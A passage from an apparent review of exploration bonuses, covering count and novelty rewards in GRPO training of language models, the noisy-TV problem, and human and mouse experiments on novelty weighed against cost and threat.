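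They added this bonus to the advantage. In a group of eight with at least one right answer, every wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38 or lower, so a bonus of 0.2 can't make it positive. But if all eight are wrong, the reward contributes nothing and the update depends only on the bonus. With c at 0.2, a wrong answer the model has never given before gets +0.2, and one it has given 100 times still gets +0.02, so training makes the model more likely to give answers that the checker has just marked wrong.

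The bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions, but it didn't reliably help on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers was the reason. Ordinary count bonuses make sense when one result is only a rough guide to an option's value. Here the checker always gives the same answer the same verdict, so the model learns nothing by repeating it.

Subtracting a constant from 1/√N improved the results. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances, zero for the fourth and negative after that. For the MATH training set, the constant was 1, so the bonus only penalised repetition. Another version penalised an answer for each copy of it in the same group. Rewarding answers that were unique in their group instead produced no meaningful improvement.

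The table gives the percentage of test problems solved at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training set | 1 try, GRPO | 1 try, count bonus minus constant | 1 try, penalty for copies | 32 tries, GRPO | 32 tries, count bonus minus constant | 32 tries, penalty for copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 | 24.2 | 22.7 | 36.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
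| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Most of these gains are small, and some are within the variation between runs. The penalty for copies mainly affected questions the model had not solved, where it raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4. The number stayed at 2.3 on solved questions.

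### Rewards for surprising wording and for uncertainty

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) also tried counting in *CDE*, but they counted whole answers instead of just final answers. They converted each answer into a short code. Most answers had the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts were of little use.

Dai and colleagues turned to two other bonuses. One rewards unusual wording, measured by how low a probability the model gave its own tokens on average. In this report's terms, it is a reward for surprise, and the model could earn it by describing a familiar method in odd words. To keep the bonus from outweighing the score, they capped it at a third of the score's size. A wrong answer scores −1, so with the full bonus it still gets −0.67.

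The cap on the bonus is meant to keep novelty from outweighing failure, but GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, seven with a bonus of 0.1 and one with the maximum of 0.33. Their total rewards are −0.9 and −0.67. If GRPO standardises these totals, as the equations in *CDE* indicate, the unusual answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. A group with one right answer and seven wrong ones would have the same advantages, so when every answer is wrong, an unusual one can be reinforced as strongly as a right one.

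Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO questions. The wording bonus, weighted heavily at first and then removed, raised the model's average over four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. When the bonus kept its full weight throughout, the average was still 48.2%.

The other bonus rewards uncertainty. It uses PPO, an older method in which a second network, the critic, predicts whether a partly written answer will succeed. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs and rewarded the model for writing text for which their predictions differed. With 16 outputs, the average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two it hardly changed.

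*CDE* proves that, under simplifying assumptions, this disagreement is proportional to a standard count-like bonus, the square root of the E3B formula. The proof relies on each output learning from a different sample of the data. If every output learns from all the data, as in the four-output version, the theorem gives a bonus of zero. That version still averaged 48.5%, so the theorem can't explain its gain. The outputs may have disagreed because they started from different random weights. *CDE* also doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so gains of two points could be partly luck.

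### Exploring failure, or narrowing more slowly

Much of this work slows the loss of variety without leading the model to new answers. After training on failures, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the same success rate on MATH over 256 tries as before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found more generally that original models overtake their trained versions when both get enough tries, and that the original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title for curriculum training.

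Some of the missing variety may still be inside the trained model. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reports that entropy collapses in a model's final layer but remains substantial in the layers before it. Using those earlier layers to choose tokens improved results with 1 to 16 tries, without further training. *LaDi-RL* (2026) explores in the model's continuous internal representations instead of in tokens, and reports better results with both one try and several.

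The best evidence of real exploration comes from a harder test by Song and colleagues, who collected 996 questions that Llama had failed to solve in 512 tries each. Models trained with either the count bonus with a constant subtracted or the penalty for copies solved more of these questions during training than models trained with GRPO. But training on these questions didn't meaningfully improve results on new ones with any method.

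Even there, the model did not calculate that a failure would be worthwhile for what it could learn from it. As with the novelty bonuses in games, an approach with a probability of 0.001 must still come up by chance before the bonus can reinforce it. But the bonuses for new answers and surprising wording can reinforce a wrong answer for being unusual, which is a reward for novelty in the full sense. The model also loses very little by giving a wrong answer. On a question where all its attempts fail, it has no better answer to give up, so these experiments don't show how large a punishment novelty could outweigh.

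*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes a more deliberate search for failure. Its "reverse GRPO" trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, and the main model then trains on these answers. Wrong answers aren't aversive for the separate model, because producing them is its task. This is closer to decoupled reinforcement learning, where one policy collects the bad experiences and the other learns from them.

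## Novelty that teaches nothing: an alarm puzzle and a 61-state experiment with people

A bonus for unusual answers can make a language model repeat mistakes that teach it nothing. Agents in games and mazes have an older version of this difficulty, called the noisy-TV problem. If an agent is rewarded for whatever it fails to predict, it will never stop watching a television that shows random static, because watching doesn't make the next frame any easier to predict.

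A reward like this could also outweigh a punishment forever, because the bonus for surprise at a random event stays the same size. A bonus based on visit counts shrinks until a fixed penalty exceeds it. Suppose a screen shows one of four symbols at random, and each look has a penalty of 0.15. Each symbol carries two bits of surprise, so an agent with a bonus of 0.1 per bit gains 0.05 by looking. It still gains 0.05 on the thousandth look, when its total loss in task reward reaches 150.

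### Why static stays surprising

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why an agent's predictions can fail. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the event may be random, the agent's model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may have missed the best predictor. Only the first is a good reason to explore, but a reward for prediction error rewards the agent for errors from all four.

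In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put a TV in a virtual maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and confirmed that randomness can be a problem for curious agents. More training doesn't solve the problem, because even an agent with a perfect model of a random event gets an average reward equal to the event's entropy. The agent therefore seeks out the most random events it can find.

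*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests an agent rewarded for prediction error on a 30 × 30 grid. Half of the grid is predictable. In the other half, every visit to a cell produces a new string of 200 random binary digits, and even the best possible predictions have an error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average error in the predictable half was still 7.11, so it seems to have learned almost nothing there.

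*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its first remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors instead of for making them. Static soon earns no reward, because the agent's predictions of it don't improve. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a test of a recent reward of this kind on one predictable and one random sequence of handwritten digits. The reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. With a rival method this took about 400 steps, and during that time the agent would have preferred the random sequence.

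Another remedy rewards only prediction errors about things the agent can affect. This works for a TV that flickers by itself but fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then cause the unpredictable changes. Lidayan and colleagues describe a bonus that would work for a TV that switches between a few preset pictures but could trap an agent in front of one that shows endless new pictures. A count bonus has the same weakness.

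### An alarm that may never ring

An agent in front of a TV can at least walk away later. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, designed a puzzle in which the first choice is permanent. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent begins by thinking these two possibilities equally likely. If the alarm does ring, each possible delay has half the probability of the one before it. The agent must choose between two modes:

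- **Inspect.** The display reports whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes blank for good.
- **Play.** The display stays on but never gives that answer. At every second step it shows a digit that the agent has picked, in a random colour.

In both modes the agent hears the alarm if it rings. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so it can learn nothing from playing.

To compare the two modes, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the record of what one agent did and saw could stand in for another's. A forger with the record of an agent that inspected could use it to produce one that might have come from an agent that played. The forger would copy the alarm signals, which are the same in both modes, and make up the display's output by following the known rule and tossing a coin for each colour. Nobody could tell the forged record from a genuine one by its statistics, whether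 or not the alarm ever rings.

The forger can't do the reverse. A record of playing in which the alarm has stayed silent, however long, fits both an alarm that will never ring and one that will ring after the record ends. The forger can only guess what inspection would have revealed, and in the worst case the guess is wrong half the time. If an agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, which is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 0.2 for one that inspects 60% of the time.

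Inspecting therefore provides everything that playing does, plus an answer that playing can't. But most common intrinsic rewards favour playing, as we can see by adding them up over the first 100 steps without discounting.

| Reward | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | At most 20.4 | About 30 |
| Surprise | 3 bits | 54 bits |
| Empowerment (after the first step) | 0 | About 50 bits |
| Information gain, first step only | 1 bit | 0 |
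| Information gain, all 100 steps | About 2 bits | About 2 bits |

The count bonus is Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count bonus, applied to the four symbols the machine can produce. After inspecting, the agent sees the same symbol at almost every step, because a blank display and a silent alarm both produce it, and the bonus for that symbol shrinks. Playing produces a wider mix of symbols, so each one is rarer and its bonus shrinks more slowly. Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises this bonus over any fixed period of 64 steps or more never inspects. Bellemare and colleagues' proof about information gain ensures a bonus when there is something to learn, but it doesn't limit the bonus when there is nothing to learn.

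An agent rewarded for surprise always plays, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. Each random colour earns it one bit, while inspection reduces its future surprise, because silence can't surprise an agent that knows the alarm will never ring.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can determine what it later observes. If the agent plays, choosing between two digits gives it one bit of control at every second step, but once it has inspected, it has no control over its blank display.

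### Which rewards for learning avoid the error

An agent rewarded for information gain inspects if it discounts later rewards or counts only a fixed number of steps, because inspection gives it one of the two available bits immediately, while the player has to wait for both. If the agent adds up its information gain forever without discounting, both modes yield exactly two bits, and it may choose either.

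The tie is possible because a patient player becomes almost certain of the answer. After ten silent alarm signals, the player believes there is only a 1 in 1,025 chance that the alarm will ring later. The worst-case error is still one half, because the test must also work for an alarm with a very long delay. So the player does poorly by Viteri and colleagues' standard, but on average it has lost little except time. They also proved that such a tie can't happen when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability.

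Not every reward for changing one's beliefs works this well. In a second puzzle, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. With information gain as the reward, the first option is worth 4 bits and the second 3. If the reward is instead the total amount by which the agent's probabilities change, the agent prefers the second option because it learns in more steps, even though it learns less. Learning all four bits at once lowers the probability of each of 15 wrong possibilities from 1/16 to 0 and raises that of the right one from 1/16 to 1, for a total change of 1.875. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining possibilities and moves their combined probability of 1/2 to the other half, for a total change of 1, so learning three bits separately earns 3.

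These results apply to ideal agents that already know how to maximise their rewards. A real agent might try both modes during training and keep what it learned from inspecting, even if it later settled on playing. Viteri and colleagues built the alarm to expose the error, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs elsewhere. They propose a score that directly measures how well an agent's record can stand in for others, but no general algorithm can compute it. A simplified version did better than a standard measure of learning on 18 of 22 small problems. In an earlier benchmark, where the criterion for success was fixed in advance, the method had no wins.

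Nothing in the alarm puzzle is unpleasant, and the agent has no task reward to lose. To find out what people will give up for novelty, we need experiments where exploring competes with money or effort.

### A bonus of four pence

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) estimated a novelty bonus in money. They scanned the brains of 15 adults who repeatedly chose one of four landscape photographs, each with its own fixed chance of paying £1. New photographs regularly replaced old ones. Participants had seen half of the photographs in an earlier task without payoffs, so these looked familiar, but participants knew no more about their chances of paying than about those of the other photographs.

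A reinforcement learning model fitted the choices best when it gave unfamiliar photographs a starting value of 41 pence and familiar ones 37 pence. This novelty bonus of 4 pence is equivalent to a rise of four percentage points in the chance of winning. It was also small in real money, because participants took home only a fifth of their winnings. The bonus ranged from −17% to +53% of a familiar photograph's starting value across participants, so some of them avoided novelty.

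Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracked the difference between the reward participants expected and the reward they got. This activity also tracked the part of the difference that came from the novelty bonus. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the brain handles novelty partly as it handles reward.

However, their model treats the bonus as an optimistic starting estimate. Someone who assumed that new photographs paid better would make the same choices and be equally disappointed when one paid nothing. The experiment therefore can't show whether people valued novelty for itself or overestimated how much money it would bring.

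Xu and colleagues could compare these explanations in their 2021 image search because an optimistic agent prefers actions it has seldom tried, while a novelty seeker also repeats familiar actions that lead to rare images. During the first search, the novelty model correctly predicted 51% of people's clicks, compared with 46% for the best model that sought uncertainty, 36% for the best optimistic model and 25% for guessing. The novelty model also did better than models in which people only learned to avoid the images they had seen most often.

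Electrical recordings from the scalp gave further evidence that novelty and surprise are separate. Novelty began to affect the signal about 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, while surprise affected it at around 300 milliseconds.

But the rarest images in that experiment were also nearest the goal, so seeking novelty was a good way to find it. Xu and colleagues predicted that people who had found one goal but expected a better one would keep exploring, and could spend a long time in any part of the environment with a lot of novelty.

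### Fifty images in random order

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested this prediction with what amounts to a noisy TV for people. Their environment had 61 states, each shown as an image. Participants moved by clicking one of three disks under each image, without knowing how the images were connected:

- Six images formed a path to a goal. At each one, one disk led a step forward and another led to a trap.
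- Two images were traps, from which the only way out led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty images made up a random part, which participants could enter from the fourth image on the path. Once there, two disks led to another of the 50 images at random, and the third always led back to the path.
- Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

Participants had to find a goal five times, and they knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 francs. They did not know that the chance of reaching any goal except one was about 1 in 100 million. For each person, the researchers chose at random whether this likely goal was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs. After the first success, someone who had found 2 francs had good reason to look for a better goal, while someone who had found 4 francs had no reason to.

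Of the 63 people recruited, two did not finish, and the researchers removed four others who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks. This left 21 people in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group. Three of the four people removed came from the 4-franc group. If they were exploring rather than inattentive, the published results understate how much people explore when they have nothing to gain.

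### How long people kept exploring

During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps but were increasingly drawn to the random part. From the first half of the search to the second, the share of time they spent in traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random part rose by about as much.

Once they had found a goal, participants could return to it in six clicks or fewer. The 2-franc group took the longest to do so and spent the largest share of its time in the random part. Across all 57 people, the value of the goal they had found had a correlation of about −0.49 with the number of clicks they then took and about −0.54 with the share of time they spent in the random part. Because the values were random, the prospect of a better goal probably caused the extra exploration.

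The 2-franc group's searches didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. The data were 3.7 times as likely if search length was unrelated to the round as if it was related. This is moderate evidence from 21 people, and four rounds gave them little time to lose interest. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random part, even though they knew no goal was worth more than the one they had.

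They might simply have been lost. To check this, Modirshanechi and colleagues ended by giving participants the images from the path, the traps, one of the random images and an image that had never appeared, and asking them to draw the connections. The score was the share of real connections that a person drew minus the share of false ones, so random drawing would score 0 on average and a perfect map 1. The groups averaged about 0.56, 0.51 and 0.44, in order of increasing goal value.

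At least 75% of participants drew each link from the traps to the end of the path, and 30 of the 57 drew all of them. 28% connected the random image to the right place on the path. Half of this group had never made that move, so they must have worked out that the images in the random part belonged together.

The maps make it unlikely that poor learning explains most of the exploration. But 27 people didn't draw the whole path, and the 4-franc group, whose visits to the random part are the hardest to explain, had the lowest average score. The test also didn't cover which disk led where. Someone could know that two images were connected and still click the wrong disk, so some of the visits could have been mistakes.

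### Two learning systems, one for money and one for novelty

Modirshanechi and colleagues modelled each person as two parallel reinforcement learning systems. One estimates how much money each action will eventually bring, and the other estimates how much novelty. The model combines the two estimates in a weighted sum, as Burda and colleagues' agent does, and picks actions with higher totals more often.

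For a person at the fourth image, going forward might have a money value of 2 and a novelty value of 0, while entering the random part has a money value of 1.5 and a novelty value of 3. If the weight is 1 on money and 0.5 on novelty, the totals are 2 for going forward and 3 for the random part. The model makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to its total. If we ignore the third disk, this person enters the random part 73% of the time. With a weight of 0.1 on novelty, the random part's total falls to 1.8 and the probability of entering it falls to 45%.

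The researchers then replaced novelty with surprise or information gain, or removed the second system and relied on optimistic starting estimates. These versions predict different behaviour in the random part. Each random move there has a probability of 1 in 50, so it gives a surprise-seeking agent 5.6 bits of surprise however often the agent makes it. For an agent seeking information gain, the attraction fades as the agent learns that the moves are random.

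Novelty in this model depends on how often a person has seen an image relative to the others, so it doesn't fade in the same way as a count bonus. Suppose someone has made 200 clicks, seen each of the 50 random images twice, and seen an image on the path 20 times. Each random image has a frequency of 1% and a novelty of 6.6 bits, while the image on the path has a frequency of 10% and a novelty of 3.3 bits. After another 200 clicks in the same proportions, these frequencies and novelties are unchanged. Relative novelty could therefore outweigh a fixed penalty for much longer than a bonus that shrinks with every visit.

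The researchers fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty best described most people's behavior, and information gain came second. Novelty also came first in each of the three groups. The novelty model predicted just over 40% of clicks in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, a conference poster (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2023), includes simulations of novelty, surprise and information-gain seekers that the researchers made before they had the data, so they were already considering novelty as an explanation.

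Still, 40% is not far above chance, and the novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a way to summarise the data and don't claim that the brain works this way. The evidence for optimism comes from the random assignment of goal values. The model provides no separate evidence for it, because the researchers let the weights on money and novelty differ between groups, so every version of the model could explore more when the known goal was worth less.

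### Whether the extra exploration was a mistake

Modirshanechi and colleagues say that people explored too much, but the 2-franc group had something to gain from exploring. A participant in that group who found the 4-franc goal at the start of the second round and kept returning to it would have earned 8 francs more. The researchers say people's mistake was to keep searching the random part when they could have worked out its structure and lost interest.

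Whether that habit is bad depends on what exploration is for. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents in many generated environments. With few exceptions, seeking information gain was the best way to discover every state and to build an accurate model. Seeking novelty was the best way to keep visiting all the states evenly, which is useful if rewards may later appear in previously empty places. Combining the two was close to the best on every measure.

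Novelty may not be the main motive in other tasks either. Gruaz and colleagues cite experiments in which surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment described people's choices well. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), which they cite for learning progress, let participants explore noisy or changeable stimuli without outside reward. Learning progress is the motive that should protect people from a noisy TV. Participants had no goal to find, so people may use novelty as a rough guide when they are searching for something and follow learning progress when they are not.

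Many researchers had thought people were immune to the noisy-TV problem because people don't sit watching grey static. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that their participants could act, as if changing channels, and that each click showed a picture with some content. They compare this to endless scrolling on social media.

### What the participants gave up

Exploring earned the 4-franc group no extra money, but it took little effort. Their pay depended only on which goals they found, so extra clicks delayed the money without reducing it. Falling into a trap just wasted a few more clicks. People therefore gave up some time and effort for novelty, and in Wittmann and colleagues' experiment they also gave up a few pence of expected winnings. Neither experiment involved anything frightening, painful or disgusting.

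Fear could reverse the effect. Wittmann and colleagues point out that rats avoid unfamiliar foods, which might make them ill, and that electric shocks can make animals avoid novelty in some tasks. They expect their method could be extended to measure the influence of fear. Modirshanechi and colleagues likewise leave the penalties for time and action to future work. Researchers could run a direct test in Modirshanechi's environment by charging people ten centimes or giving them a mild shock for each click in the random part, then increasing the charge or shock until people stayed on the path.

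## Mice and an unfamiliar object: curiosity weighed against danger

Unlike a new picture on a screen, a new object might be dangerous to a mouse. It might lead to food, or a predator might be nearby. Mice typically approach the object briefly, run away and come back. Some soon relax, while others stay wary for as long as they were observed.

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let each mouse get used to an empty 60 cm by 60 cm arena for 25 minutes a day for two days. They then taped a toy made of plastic blocks or rubber to the floor near one corner and put the mouse back for 25 minutes a day for at least four days. The toy never moved, and it gave the mouse no food and did it no harm.

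Software tracked the mouse's nose and tail on video. A visit began when either came within 7 cm of the toy's centre. If the nose stayed closer to the toy than the tail throughout the visit, the researchers called it an approach with the tail behind, which they took as a sign of caution. If the tail was closer at any point, they called it an approach with the tail exposed, which they took as a sign of confidence.

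All 26 mice kept their tails behind them at first. Some began to expose their tails later in the first day, and others never did. These differences were stable. The time a mouse spent near the toy on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second, but did not reliably correlate with the time it had spent in the same corner when it was empty.

A separate comparison used nine mice that had already met the toy in their home cages and nine that had not. The mice that knew the toy also started cautiously, since they had never seen it in the arena, but they soon exposed their tails and spent more time near the toy than the others. Unfamiliarity therefore made mice more hesitant, whereas a simple novelty bonus would make them less hesitant.

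### A threat signal in the tail of the striatum

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. In much of the brain's striatum, its release tracks the difference between expected and actual reward. The rearmost part, called the tail of the striatum, works differently. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) found that new cues caused a strong release of dopamine in the tail. This response then declined at a rate that depended on what the cue predicted. In the ventral striatum, new cues had no such effect until the researchers paired them with a reward.

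Akiti and colleagues measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 15 mice. Dopamine rose at about the moment a mouse was closest to the toy and turned to leave. Mice with larger rises spent less time near the toy and took longer to expose their tails.

To test whether dopamine caused the hesitation, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that reach this region in 17 mice and gave 17 control mice a harmless injection. The mice without these neurons still approached cautiously at first, but they later spent more time near the toy (p = 0.030) and exposed their tails more often (p = 0.010) than the controls. Dopamine in this region therefore seems to hold mice back from confident approaches, though they can be cautious at first without it.

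Akiti and colleagues explain this with a reinforcement learning model that predicts threat instead of reward. The mouse has one threat estimate for being at the toy and another for approaching it. The first starts above zero because the toy is conspicuous, and falls after each harmless visit. The second starts at zero and moves towards the first, so it rises before it falls.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this can trap a mouse. Suppose the estimated threat at the toy starts at 1, and each visit moves both estimates a fifth of the way to their targets. The estimate for approaching is 0.2 after one visit, peaks at 0.41 after four or five, and drops to 0.06 after twenty. If the mouse stays away only when this estimate is above 0.5, it keeps visiting and eventually learns that the toy is harmless.

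If the mouse's first guess of the threat at the toy is 1.5 instead, the estimate for approaching reaches 0.58 after three visits. The mouse then stays away and learns nothing more. This is like the hot stove effect, except that the mouse stays away because of its first guess rather than a bad experience.

The full model also includes uncertainty, which shrinks with each visit. The mouse approaches cautiously while it is unsure whether the threat is above its limit, and confidently once it is almost certain that the threat is below it.

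It is less clear that the dopamine signal represents threat. Menegas and colleagues found that rewarding and neutral events also triggered it, so it may instead represent how striking something is. Akiti and colleagues built another model on this idea. In it, a moderately striking object attracts investigation and a very striking one drives the mouse away. This model produced similar behaviour.

In a later experiment from the same laboratory, avoiding a threat could mean going without water. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) had thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water from an arena with a "monster" at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster moved back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter, but it never hurt the mice.

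All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, but most then fled without drinking. Later that day, they increasingly turned back before reaching the line. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when mice drank. It rose more for a large monster than for a small one, and mice also avoided the large one more.

The mice were thirsty, so the water they gave up is evidence that they disliked the monster. The toy experiment lacks a separate measure like this. Over several sessions the mice collected more water, although they still hurried back to the shelter. But they were facing the monster for a known reward, so their persistence doesn't show that curiosity can outweigh fear.

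### Curiosity that runs down and recovers

Akiti and colleagues' threat model explains why a mouse stays away from the toy, but not why it approaches. They assume that another system provides the urge to approach. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) combines the urge and the fear in one model, fitted to the same 26 mice.

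The simulated mouse is a Bayes-adaptive planner, so it considers what it might learn from each visit. It can be in the nest (which stands for anywhere away from the toy), at the toy cautiously, at the toy confidently, or on its way back. Its model of the world includes a predator that could notice it at the toy, after which it would either escape or die. A confident visit satisfies more curiosity, because the mouse can attend to the toy instead of watching for predators. A cautious visit gives the mouse a better chance of escape.

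The urge to explore comes from an intrinsic reward, which the mouse draws from a limited pool. On each turn at the toy, it receives a fraction ω of the pool G, and the pool shrinks by the same amount. The pool also refills by a small amount f on every turn, up to its starting size G₀:

G(t + 1) = min[(1 − ω) × G(t) + f, G₀].

Shen and Dayan set ω at 1.1/G₀ for confident visits and at 89% of that for cautious ones. A mouse with a full pool therefore gets 1.1 from its first confident turn, or 0.98 from its first cautious one, whatever the pool's size. A larger pool makes the mouse's curiosity last longer, but no stronger at first.

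The refilling represents forgetting, or the possibility that the toy has changed, and it keeps the mouse coming back. Suppose G₀ is 11, so that ω is 0.1 for confident visits, and f is 0.08. If the mouse visits only when the first turn would bring at least 0.4, it needs a pool of at least 4. A two-turn visit takes about 0.76 out of the pool, and replacing that takes nine or ten turns. The mouse therefore settles into one short visit about every ten turns. With an ordinary count bonus, which never recovers, the mouse would eventually stop visiting.

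### A danger that grows with every turn

The mouse believes that a predator is more likely to notice it the longer it stays. Its estimate of the hazard, the chance that a predator notices it on turn τ of a visit, is

h_τ = h_{τ−1} + (1 − h_{τ−1})θ_τ.

Here θ_τ is the danger added by turn τ, as a share of the remaining chance of safety. The first turn is safe, so θ₁ and h₁ are both 0.

If θ₂ = 0.2, θ₃ = 0.25 and θ₄ = 0.5 (invented values), the hazard is 0.2 on the second turn, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 on the third, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on the fourth. The hazard returns to 0 when the mouse goes back to the nest, which explains why the mouse makes many short visits instead of one long one.

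Now consider a visit of two turns, again with invented numbers. The mouse gets an intrinsic reward of 1.8 if it is cautious and 2.0 if it is confident. If a predator notices it, the mouse has a 10% chance of dying when cautious and a 20% chance when confident. It counts death as a loss of 20. We ignore the effort of travelling and the value of what the mouse might learn.

- A cautious visit is worth 1.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4.
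- A confident visit is worth 2.0 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2.

The mouse therefore goes to the toy but keeps its tail behind its body. If it thought the hazard was below 10%, a confident visit would be worth more than a cautious one.

No predator ever comes, so each visit is evidence of safety. A mouse learns less from each visit the more firmly it held its original belief. If that belief carries as much weight as w earlier observations, n safe visits multiply the expected θ₂ by w/(w + n).

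Suppose one mouse has a flexible belief with a weight of 2.5 and another has a rigid belief with a weight of 50. Both initially expect a 20% hazard on the second turn. Each visit reduces the intrinsic reward from the next one by 5%, and we ignore refilling.

| Mouse | Safe visits so far | Expected hazard on turn 2 | Value of a cautious visit | Value of a confident visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 20% | 1.40 | 1.20 |
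| Flexible | 10 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Rigid | 10 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Rigid | 50 | 10% | −0.06 | −0.25 |

After ten visits, the flexible mouse is ready to approach the toy confidently. The rigid mouse has had the same experience but is still cautious. After 50 safe visits, it thinks the toy is half as dangerous as it did at first, but it would still rather stay in the nest because its curiosity has fallen faster than its fear.

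### What a short visit cannot teach

The rigid mouse also doesn't collect the evidence it needs about longer visits. A safe two-turn visit lowers its estimate of θ₂, which makes longer visits look a little safer too. But its estimates of θ₃ and θ₄ don't change, because the mouse left before those turns. Even if thousands of two-turn visits reduced its estimate of θ₂ to 0, the mouse would still expect a hazard of 25% on the third turn. It can correct that estimate only by staying for a third turn, and the estimate makes it less likely to stay.

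Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Players in the bean game described earlier had the same difficulty with beans they refused to eat. The mouse does sample the toy, but in a way that lets it learn little about what it fears most.

Still, each time the pool refills, the mouse makes another short visit and becomes slightly less afraid of the second turn. Shen and Dayan therefore predict that even the most timid mice would eventually approach with their tails exposed, though this could take a very long time. The 100 minutes of behaviour they analysed were too short to test this prediction.

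### Counting only the worst outcomes

Two mice with the same beliefs may behave differently because one of them cares more about the worst that could happen. Shen and Dayan represent this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst fraction α of possible outcomes. If α is 1, the mouse averages over all outcomes, like an ordinary reward maximiser. The smaller α is, the more the mouse avoids risk.

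In the first cautious visit above, the mouse has a 2% chance of dying. If α is 0.5, it considers only the worse half of the outcomes. All the deaths fall in that half, so they make up 4% of it, and the visit is worth 1.8 − 0.04 × 20 = 1.0 instead of 1.4. A confident visit is worth only 0.4 instead of 1.2. If α is 0.1, deaths make up 20% of what the mouse considers, so a cautious visit is worth −2.2 and the mouse never leaves the nest. (Shen and Dayan apply the measure separately at each step, so risks that come one after another can weigh even more heavily.)

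### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan sorted the 26 mice by how their visits changed over time:

- **12 brave mice** moved from cautious to confident visits, and then spent less time near the toy as their interest faded.
- **5 intermediate mice** also became confident, but spent about as much time near the toy at the end as when they first became confident.
- **9 timid mice** never became confident. They visited less often as time went on, but they did keep visiting.

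All three groups began cautiously because they had similar expectations about the second turn. The fitted value of θ₂ averaged 0.22 for brave mice, 0.26 for intermediate mice and 0.28 for timid mice. The timid mice differed more from the others in expecting greater danger on later turns and holding their beliefs more rigidly. They also had lower values of α.

In the model, brave mice have flexible beliefs, so their fear falls while they are still curious. They then make longer, confident visits until the pool runs low. Intermediate mice keep visiting because their pool is large or refills quickly.

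The model reproduces these patterns well, but it has nine adjustable parameters for each mouse: six for its beliefs about danger, one for α and two for its curiosity. Shen and Dayan reduced each mouse's behaviour to only four or five numbers before fitting the model, so a good fit is weak evidence that mice work this way.

The model can't reproduce the way some mice made shorter visits as they lost interest, and it doesn't account well for mice that suddenly switched from short visits to long ones.

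Eight of the nine mice that already knew the toy behaved like brave mice, and the ninth behaved like an intermediate one. Those eight had lower expected hazards and smaller curiosity pools than brave mice that had never seen the toy. Familiarity seems to have reduced both fear and attraction, which suggests that novelty had been a source of both.

### Growing fear or fading curiosity

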